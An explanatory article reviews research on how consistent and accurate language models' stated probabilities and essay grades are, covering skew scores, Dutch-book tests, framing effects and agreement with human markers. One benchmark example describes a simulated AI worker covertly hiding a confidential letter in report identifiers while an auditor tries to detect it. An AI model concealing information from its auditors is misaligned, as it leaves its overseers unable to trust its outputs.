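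Human forecasters face a similar problem with distant events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their accuracy on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equal. Their short-term records therefore give no reason to prefer either group where they disagree about risks later in the century.

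## Chances of success and failure that do not add up to 100%

Even when a percentage can never be compared with a real outcome, a reader can ask the same model for the chance of the opposite outcome and check whether the two add up to 100%. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) does this with 60 invented everyday situations whose true odds nobody knows, such as a clothing shop that may start selling online or a person two weeks into a home exercise routine. In another, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but finds some topics less familiar than others. The model reads this description and gives the probability that the student passes, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and separately reads the same text and gives the probability that the student does not pass.

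Sixteen models answered each question five to ten times. They were instructed to judge as an outside observer, regardless of whether the outcome would be good or bad. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50%, which they treated as refusals to commit, but including those answers would have changed the results little.

GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the highest score, +16.6, meaning its two answers added up to 116.6% on average. Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1, GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +4.2. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) averaged less than 100%. Cho and Koshiyama call these two pessimistic and the other fourteen optimistic.

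### What the score measures

The score is called Skew. With s⁺ for the stated chance of success and s⁻ for the stated chance of failure, both in percent, it is

Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻).

The part in brackets is the chance of success that the answer about failure implies. Without the brackets, the formula becomes

Skew = s⁺ + s⁻ − 100.

Skew is the amount by which the two answers together exceed 100%. If a model gives the student a 70% chance of passing and a 40% chance of failing, the skew is +10 percentage points. Swapping the two answers leaves the skew at +10, although failing is now rated more likely than passing. If the model gives an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, the skew is zero, even if students like this one pass only 30% of the time.

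The paper's labels can be odd. In an example from its abstract, a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most people would call that optimistic, but it scores −15, which the formula counts as pessimism. In another example, GPT-5.4 gave the exam student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, for a score of −8.

A Skew of +10 measures how much an estimate depends on whether the question is about success or failure. If a model writes "70% likely to succeed", it might have written "40% likely to fail" if asked about failure, which would imply a 60% chance of success. But the average Skew is a poor correction for a single percentage, because the Skew varies between situations. GPT-5.4's answers about the exam added up to 92%, while its average total was 110%.

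Skew also makes differences between models look larger than they are in the estimates. On health habits such as exercise, GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −10.2. This 30-point gap is spread over two answers, so a single estimate would differ by about 15 points on average, although the paper describes the answers as differing by 30 percentage points depending on the model.

### Optimism, or rating up whatever the question asks about

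Cho and Koshiyama also split the score into two parts, how far the average success estimate is from 50% and how far the average failure estimate is from 50%. The table adds 50 back to each part to show the averages. The last column gives the chance of success as the average of the success estimate and 100 minus the failure estimate, (s⁺ + 100 − s⁻) / 2. The figures come from a smaller pilot, so some scores differ slightly from the main results.

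| | Success | Failure | Skew | Success, using both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini rated both success and failure above 50%, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as joint inflation rather than optimism in one direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated failure more likely than success. That is pessimism by the paper's own definitions, but Cho and Koshiyama call both models moderately optimistic. When both answers are used, these two models are slightly more pessimistic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models they call pessimistic, and all six models are within about five points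 of one another.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates as too low for opportunities and nearly accurate for failure. "Accurate" here means close to 50%, but there is no reason to think that 50% is the right average for these situations. Sonnet's estimates could equally be right for success and too low for failure.

Most of these results therefore look more like a tendency to overestimate the chance of whatever the question asks about than like optimism. An older forecasting test, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), also suggests this. Twelve models gave the events in 31 questions an average probability of 57%, but only 14 of the events (45%) happened. The gap could be chance, because a 57% average implies about 18 events, only four more than happened.

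A tendency to say yes too readily is not a good explanation for chances of success and failure that do not add up to 100%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, all five leaned towards "no". Four did so even when asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

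Models don't give high numbers to everything, however. In a pilot with ten situations and seven models, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly the model would recommend an action, such as attempting a harder recipe for dinner guests, and how strongly it would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven models now had negative scores, from about −13 to −70. Llama 3.3-70B's two ratings added up to only about 30 out of 100. When they asked instead how significant the opportunities and the risks were, all seven models scored between +16 and +42. These ratings don't have to add up to 100, since a situation can contain both large risks and large opportunities, so the scores aren't errors in the way that 116.6% is. But they show that you can't predict even the sign of a model's score on one kind of question from its score on another.

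*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) uses the same sum for pairs of opposite words. If a model takes "likely" to mean 80% and "unlikely" to mean 20%, the pair scores zero because the two add up to 100%. The paper describes any other score only as the two words failing to divide up the scale, which would be a better description of Skew too.

### When the text states the odds

Cho and Koshiyama included 15 control questions in which the text gives the probability or makes it easy to calculate. In one, a graduate programme accepts 25% of applicants, and in another, the model has to give the chance that a card is a heart. Every model gave the right figure, and the average offset was 0.00. The models that gave inconsistent answers about the exam could therefore read a percentage and subtract it from 100, and their answers were distorted only when they had to estimate the number themselves.

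This result is the most useful one for someone reading an uncited estimate. If a model's percentage repeats a base rate from a source, the chances of success and failure probably add up to 100%, and the reader can check the source. However, the control is an easy case, because a real applicant may have better grades than most, and a model that adjusts the 25% for this is constructing a number again.

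Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, tested optimism more directly by changing how much somebody wanted an outcome while keeping the stated odds the same. A prompt might say that a team won 50% of 100 simulations. The four models in the main experiment kept to the stated figure when they had no role to play. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed wishful thinking when it played a character who followed football, giving 66.5% to a highly desirable result and 40.0% to a highly undesirable one. In a second experiment, about drawing balls from an urn, some other models did the same when told to let emotions guide them and feel hopeful. The study used models from early 2025 or before and always gave them a probability, so it can't rule out wishful thinking in estimates that a model makes itself.

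Even when a probability can be calculated, a model may give inconsistent answers if it guesses instead. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Google's small Gemma 2 9B for intuitive probabilities of dice rolls, such as eight ten-sided dice adding up to more than 15. When they asked about an event and its opposite separately, the sum of the two answers was off from 100% by an average of 13 to 14 percentage points, either above or below. When they put both questions in one prompt and let the model reason first, the gap almost vanished and the estimates also became more accurate. If an article gives "70% success, 30% failure" in one sentence, the correct total is therefore only weak evidence that the numbers are reliable, because the model already had the first number in its context when it wrote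 the second.

A model's advice can also change with the wording, even when the odds are correct. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims, and stated the odds either as a gain or as a loss. For example, a treatment might have a "60% chance of a favourable outcome" or a "40% chance of not achieving" it. The models recommended the action, advised against it or said they were uncertain. The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but it changed from yes to no in only 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording.

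Random variation explains little of this, since repeating the same wording changed the advice only about 7% of the time in a follow-up with three of the models. In the same follow-up, stating the chances of success and failure together lowered the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%. Telling the models to look past the wording lowered it only to 22.8%. Zhang and colleagues point out that more consistent advice isn't necessarily better.

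### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven open models before and after post-training to see where the inconsistency comes from. The table shows the Skew of the nine models from the Qwen and Llama families.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
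| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |

All five Qwen scores fell and all four Llama scores rose. Of the other two models, Gemma-2-2b rose by 53.5 points and Mistral-Small-24B fell by 2.8, though only about a tenth of the Mistral model's answers before post-training were usable. Around 40% of the two larger Llama models' answers at that stage were also unusable.

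The results are good evidence that post-training can change how a model's probabilities add up, and that the direction of the change depends on how the developer does the post-training. Cho and Koshiyama's claim that post-training sets the sign of the bias is too strong, because five of the eleven models kept the same sign. A lower score isn't always an improvement. Qwen3-14B became almost perfectly consistent, but Qwen3-4B, which had been almost perfectly consistent before post-training, ended up 15.5 points short of 100%.

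The paper suggests that Qwen's training rewards truthfulness more and Llama's rewards helpfulness more, but nobody has tested this. Models within a family also share much of their training, so the five Qwen results are closer to one repeated observation than to five independent ones.

Some favourable judgements seem to predate post-training. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recognised only 19.0% of the unsound proposals before post-training and 19.2% after it, and approved more than 92% of the sound ones in both cases. A harsher prompt changed the results far more than post-training did, but mostly by making the model reject nearly everything. With that prompt, the model before post-training recognised 98.7% of the unsound proposals but approved only 3.4% of the sound ones.

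### A warning and an added sentence

Cho and Koshiyama tried a milder instruction on GPT-5.4. They warned the model that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 percentage points, from 49.5% to 46.0% after rounding. They compare this drop with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias.

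The comparison isn't quite valid, because Skew adds two estimates. If the answers about success and failure had each fallen by 3.6 points, Skew would have fallen by 7.2. And a model that followed the warning exactly would lower its estimates for success and raise its estimates for failure, which could leave the sum unchanged. The test shows that a general warning moved GPT-5.4's percentages only slightly, but not that the inconsistency is hard to remove. Asking the model to make the two answers add up to 100% would be a more natural remedy.

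Adding one sentence about the situation changed the estimate much more than the warning did. For a start-up that might run out of money, the favourable sentence was that the company had kept several customers for multiple contract cycles, and the unfavourable one was that its expenses were growing almost as fast as its revenue. Across situations like this, a favourable sentence raised the estimate by 13 to 15 points and an unfavourable one lowered it by 7 to 10. The gap between the two was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

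Cho and Koshiyama call this susceptibility to narrative, but the sentences contain relevant facts, and a good forecaster would change the estimate too. Without the true odds, nobody can say whether 20 points is too much. The change is still a serious problem for a reader who sees only the result. If an article gives a start-up a 65% chance of survival, the person who prompted the model may have mentioned the loyal customers and left out the expenses. If they had mentioned the expenses and left out the customers, the figure might have been 45%.

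## Testing a model's probabilities against one another

The simplest of many consistency tests is to ask a model separately for the chances of success and failure, which should add up to 100%. Other tests can use any group of questions whose answers are linked by the rules of probability. The true probabilities obey those rules, so the size of a contradiction sets a minimum for the model's error. If a model gives a merger a 70% chance of going through and a 40% chance of falling through, its two errors add up to at least 10 percentage points, whatever the real chance is.

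Removing a contradiction between a model's probabilities can improve their score whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a merger a 70% chance of going through and a 40% chance of falling through. Taking five points off each answer gives 65% and 35%, which add up to 100%. If the merger goes through, the squared errors add up to 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 for the original pair and 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 for the new pair. If it falls through, the totals are 0.85 and 0.845. The correction reduces the total by only 0.005 in either case. If the real chance of the merger going through is 20%, both pairs are badly wrong, and the contradiction accounts for very little of the error.

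### Answers pulled towards 50%

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as rainy and cold. The other half were mostly about politics and the economy. For each pair, they asked separately for the chance of each event, of both, of at least one, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

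P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

When people answer such questions, the top sum, which has two plus terms and two minus terms, comes out at about zero. The bottom sum has an extra plus term and comes out too high. Sums with two extra plus terms are off by about twice as much. The four models showed the same pattern.

One explanation is that the model shifts every answer towards 50%. Suppose its underlying chances are 50% for rain, 40% for cold, 20% for both and 70% for at least one, and each answer moves a fifth of the way to 50%. The model then gives 50%, 42%, 26% and 66%. The top sum is still zero (50 + 42 − 26 − 66), although three of the four numbers have changed. The answer for cold without rain rises from 20% to 26%, so the bottom sum is 50 + 26 − 66 = 10 points. A model can therefore pass one test despite a bias that another test detects.

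Zhu and Griffiths favour this explanation, but their data also fit a rival theory, in which random errors corrupt the samples behind each judgement. The larger models had smaller deviations, but no model was fully consistent.

GPT-5 does much better on at least one rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports that GPT-5 followed this rule almost perfectly in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), which compared the model with human judges. This doesn't hold for every kind of question, since the later GPT-5.4's totals averaged 110% on Cho and Koshiyama's everyday situations.

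### Betting against a model

Deviations from different probability rules are hard to compare, but they can all be measured in money by treating the model's probabilities as betting odds. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance in one wording and a 40% chance in another wording with the same meaning. A trader can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens for 40 cents, and sell an identical ticket for 70 cents. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps 30 cents whether or not the event happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a guaranteed profit like this exists exactly when a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability.

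Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, score models by this profit. At fixed prices the trader could repeat the bet forever, so in their version each bet moves the price. In the example, the trader does best by moving both prices to 55.5%. The profit, in the units of the scoring rule, is

ln(0.555/0.7) + ln(0.555/0.4) ≈ 0.095 if the event happens

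ln(0.445/0.3) + ln(0.445/0.6) ≈ 0.095 if it doesn't.

Contradictions near 0% and 100% count for more in the score. Giving an event 50% and its opposite 60% allows a profit of 0.010, while giving them 89% and 1% allows 0.057, even though both totals are ten points away from 100%.

The team tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ten rules. One is that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, must equal the chance of both. A model failed a test if a bettor could exploit the inconsistency in its probabilities for a profit of at least 0.01. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed between 24% and 65% of the tests, depending on the rule. It failed 58% of the tests that compared the chances of an event and its opposite.

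Models with fewer contradictions generally forecast better, but the strength of this relationship depended on the rule. For the rule about A and B, the correlation between a model's contradictions and its Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Checking whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% is the easiest test for a reader to run, but it is one of the weaker guides to accuracy. Its correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, models whose pairs came closer to 100% were if anything slightly worse forecasters.

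Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied the betting test to fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model received 60 days of a share's returns and gave the chance that the next day's return would be within various ranges. In one case, the chances were 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for either, even though the first two add up to 78.33%.

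They limited the total stake to $1, so the guaranteed profit equals how far at least one of the probabilities has to move to make the whole set consistent. The average was 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the fifteen, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores differed far less than the consistency results, with all fifteen between 0.197 and 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the share prices in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

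GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the user made irrelevant remarks, such as that their phone battery was at 70%. The effect was larger when the user said they felt optimistic about the share, or that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Some remarks increased the contradictions about tenfold. Perhaps the 70% raised the model's estimates for both an event and its opposite. The contradictions almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions about a share in one reply.

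The test also works when the outcome is years away. GPT-OSS-120B's average was 0.7 to 0.8 points for a single day's return two, five or ten years later, compared with 0.2 for the next day's return.

### Two routes to one probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a rule that involves an unknown fact, such as whether a newspaper is careful. Write X for the event and z for each possible state of the unknown fact. The law of total probability is

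P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z), summed over all states z.

P(X | z) is the chance of X if z is true. A model can give P(X) directly, or somebody can calculate it from the model's answers to the other questions.

One item is about whether an invented textile plant will close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and 65% of sources are careful. Two sources report that the plant will stay open and one that it will close. The prompt also lists how many of each source's past reports were correct.

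From this information, the chance that one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful comes to 25.8%. The chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so overall it is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asks for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. Suppose a model gets all the parts right but gives a direct answer of 40%. The two routes differ by about nine percentage points. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

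ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.307/0.693) ≈ −0.405 + 0.814 ≈ 0.41.

On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

The table shows the average gap over 90 items, in log-odds and percentage points. The noise and persistent columns are also in log-odds and come from a subset of the items.

| | Gap | Gap in points | Rewording noise | Persistent contradiction | Reasoning tokens per answer |
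|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

When the prompt stated every number and the item was a plain calculation, all seven models were nearly consistent. The largest gaps came from items that described the evidence only in words such as "usually" and asked about a claim with several parts that all had to be true. On those items, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Vague wording alone doesn't explain these gaps, because both models had gaps of about 0.1 or less on verbal descriptions of a machine with one of three possible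 faults.

DeepSeek made a mistake on a related kind of item, about 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. It was asked how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if somebody charged it slowly. DeepSeek correctly gave the share of batteries from each line (54% and 46%) and the success rate of slow charging for each (79% and 39%), which together imply 60.5%. But its direct answer was 67.35%, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the better, older line. GLM also gave the correct shares and success rates but made the same kind of mistake about fast charging.

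### Rewording noise and persistent contradiction

The two routes can give different probabilities because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question. Potash therefore asked some items in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the gaps between the routes are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero and the problem is noise from the wording, but if the gap is +0.3 every time, the model contradicts itself whatever the wording.

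With three wordings, some noise remains in the average, so Potash subtracts it:

persistent² = average of (mean gap per item)² − noise²/3.

The noise figure is the typical standard deviation of the gap across wordings. The persistent figure averages the squared gaps, so a few large gaps can push it above the average gap. This happens with DeepSeek, which has almost no gap on most items and a large one on a few.

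GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gap is mostly noise, so averaging its answers to several wordings should help, whereas Gemini's mostly persists across wordings. The part of the gap that persists is statistically distinguishable from zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate for this part is 0.00, but its 95% interval reaches 0.14, so we can't conclude that it is better than GPT-6.1 Sol.

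A fixed correction would not remove the persistent part, because that part differs from item to item. On average, Haiku's direct answers were slightly higher than the calculated ones and Gemini's were slightly lower, but these tendencies explain only a small part of the contradictions.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. The two most consistent models wrote the least, but the models differ in many other ways and did not all run at the same effort setting. For a fairer comparison, Potash looked at different wordings of the same item within each model and checked whether the wording that led to more reasoning also led to a smaller gap. The correlations between reasoning length and gap were between −0.08 and +0.13, none distinguishable from zero.

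### Larger gaps and larger errors

Because Potash's items have exact answers, they also show that larger contradictions tend to accompany larger errors. Within each model, the correlation between the gap and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1.

Part of this link is arithmetic. The gap is the difference between the direct answer's error and the calculated answer's error, so it can't be larger than the two errors combined:

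|gap| ≤ |direct error| + |calculated error|.

In the textile example, the answers of 40% and 30.7% are 0.41 apart in log-odds, so their errors must add up to at least 0.41, whatever the true value is. A large gap therefore means that at least one answer has a large error. If the two errors were unrelated, equally large on average and followed bell curves, this effect alone would produce a correlation of about 0.37 between gap and error. The observed correlations are somewhat higher, perhaps because difficult items cause larger errors on both routes.

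Because of the arithmetic, a large gap is a dependable warning that a number is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. When the gap was above 0.5, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Over all items, the calculated answer was closer less than half the time for every model, so breaking a question into parts doesn't generally give a better percentage.

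A small gap is even weaker evidence. When the two routes agreed to within 0.1, the direct answers were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, which is about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error comes from how a model translates a word such as "usually" into a number, and it can make the same mistake on both routes.

Potash supplied the evidence in the prompt, which is the main limit on applying the results to uncited estimates. Every question about the textile plant came with the same reports and track records. A model that gives start-ups a 30% chance of failure usually relies on what it learned in training, and it may draw on different facts when asked about start-ups with outside funding than when asked about those without it. The contradictions could then be much larger than 1.5 or 6 points. Andrews and Sarkar also supplied the data. Paleka and colleagues asked about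 real events without providing news, which is closer to the usual situation, but their models date from 2024.

### A model built to give probabilities

Jev, a model from TypeSafe, answers questions with probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe says it trained Jev to make calibrated decisions. In a September 2026 audit, Li and colleagues gave Jev 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked in separate questions whether it applied and whether it did not.

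The sum of Jev's two answers missed 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times as much as the variation between its answers to identical requests would explain. The open model Qwen3.8-27B missed by 12.2 points when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 29.3 when the researchers used its token probabilities for "yes" and "no". Training a model to give probabilities may therefore help, but a comparison with one ordinary model can't establish this, and the researchers had switched off Qwen's reasoning. Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average, so anyone who adds them up will get a total that is too high.

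Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, compared two ways of sorting customer requests into 150 types. A model either chose directly among all the types, or gave probabilities for ten broad categories and for the types within each, and Joy multiplied the two. As in Potash's test, the better method depended on the model. Multiplying lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points but raised that of Laya, a small open model, by 21.3.

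### Passing without knowing anything

Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their tests by giving every label a probability of one third and every negated label a probability of two thirds.

A model can also pass a consistency test easily by giving very high percentages. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) used questions that take two steps to answer. The chance of getting the whole question right should equal the chance of getting the first step right multiplied by the chance of then getting the second right. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters appeared to follow this rule because it mostly stated a confidence close to 100%, and 100% times 100% is 100%. The same model failed badly when the researchers sampled 16 answers to each factual question and added up its confidence in the different answers. At most one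 answer could be right, so the total should have been no more than 100%, but it was about 600% on average.

### Comparing with a known probability

Consistency tests can't show how far a single percentage is from the truth. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, measure this directly with simulated cases whose exact probabilities they can calculate. In one simulation, an AI worker gives each report a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time, the worker hides a confidential letter at a particular position. An auditor knows only that the confidential letter is one of the eight from a to h, and finds an "h" at that position. A hidden letter would always fall in this range, while a random one would do so 8 times in 26, so the chance that the worker hid the letter is

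1 / (1 + 8/26) = 26/34 ≈ 76.5%.

The models have to work out from examples which position matters. The other simulations are about whether a journal accepts a paper and whether a company defaults on its debts. With 25 examples each, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest of the 16 models to the true probabilities for papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two simulations.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that is zero for the exact probability. If the true chance is 24%, an answer of 55% gets a penalty of about 0.2, and an answer of 68% gets about 0.4. On the task about papers, GPT-5.6 Luna's average penalty rose from 0.199 without examples to 0.411 with 50, while Jev's fell from 0.248 to 0.203. Luna improved with examples on the task about company defaults, so more evidence in the prompt can make a model's percentages better or worse depending on the task. Because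 the cases follow invented rules, the scores mostly measure how well a model learns from examples, and are weaker evidence about percentages given from memory.

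## Grades and scores given by models

Grades are harder to check than forecasts because no later event will show that an essay graded 63 out of 100 deserved 61. Researchers therefore test grades indirectly. They ask the model to grade the same work again, compare its grades with those of trained people, or check whether the grades predict later outcomes, such as whether a conference accepts a paper.

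All of these tests have weaknesses. A model that gives every essay 63 is perfectly repeatable, but its grades don't distinguish good essays from bad ones. Human graders often disagree with one another, and the later outcome usually depends on other people's opinions too.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a teacher gives two essays 50, six essays 60 and two essays 70. A model that writes 60 every time agrees with the teacher on six of the ten and is never more than 10 points off, without having read anything. Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement in essay grading, corrects for this:

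κ = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap if the same grades were paired at random)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If 10 points count as one step, the average squared gap for the model that always writes 60 is 0.4. Pairing the grades at random also gives 0.4, so the model's κ is 0.

Now suppose another model agrees with the teacher on eight essays but gives 60 to one of the 50s and one of the 70s. The average squared gap is 2/10 = 0.2. Pairing each of the teacher's ten grades with each of the model's ten gives 100 pairs with an average squared gap of 0.6, so

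κ = 1 − 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.67.

Correlation is a weaker test, because it measures only whether two sets of grades rise and fall together. If a model marked every essay exactly 10 points too low, its correlation with the teacher would be a perfect 1, but κ would be 0.44. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, gives this as a reason to prefer weighted kappa.

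### 761 psychology assignments

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) used 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had marked for students' degrees. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same work out of 100, without seeing any marked examples. The team tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate prompt for each model and tested it on the other 608.

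| | κ, GPT-5.4 | κ, Claude Opus 4.6 | κ, Gemini 3 Flash | Average error | Same degree class as the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 5.0–6.3 points | 55–62% |
| Nottingham | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 5.1–5.9 points | 48–57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 8.3–8.6 points | 34–37% |

GPT-5.4 agreed best with the human markers at Cambridge and worst at the other two universities, so a model's good result at one university is weak evidence of how it will do at another. The mix of good and bad work explains only about an eighth of the difference in error between Cambridge and Manchester. Even among assignments that humans marked in the 60s, the models' combined mark was off by 5.4 points at Manchester and 2.4 at Cambridge.

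Human markers do not always agree closely with each other, so the standard for models is modest. In an older study of a British psychology degree, the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. The best model's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester. But each assignment had only one human mark, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed on this work.

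Each model's marks for the same assignment were far closer to each other than to the staff's. When each model marked 165 of the assignments five times, the typical spread of its marks for the same assignment was 0.01 points for Gemini, 0.05 for Claude and 0.73 for GPT-5.4. The team had set the randomness to zero, so marks given in an ordinary chat would probably vary more. A model can evidently repeat a mark to within a tenth of a point and still be eight points away from the human mark. The confidence that the models reported in each mark was uninformative.

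The choice of prompt affected Gemini's accuracy much more than GPT-5.4's. Across the 27 prompts, Gemini's root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points, while GPT-5.4's ranged from 8.8 to 9.5. Adding the university's full marking criteria helped none of the models and raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 points.

### Twelve models on school essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays. The models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba, and graded each essay at least three times.

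Agreement was again moderate, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model, but the models differed greatly in severity. On the Brazilian essays, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, or 22 on a 100-point scale. Two models can therefore be about equally good at ranking essays and still give the same essay very different grades. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between two trained people. Eleven graders will always have a wider range than two, but after allowing for this, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

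Averaging several grades from the same model made them more stable but no more accurate, because a model that grades strictly does so every time. Comparing a model's grades with human grades on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that could be removed.

Other studies report both better and worse agreement. *iRULER* (2026) found a weighted kappa of 0.68 on 640 short essays by learners of English, while *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found −0.01 for Claude 3.5 on university essays.

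### Predicting which papers a conference accepts

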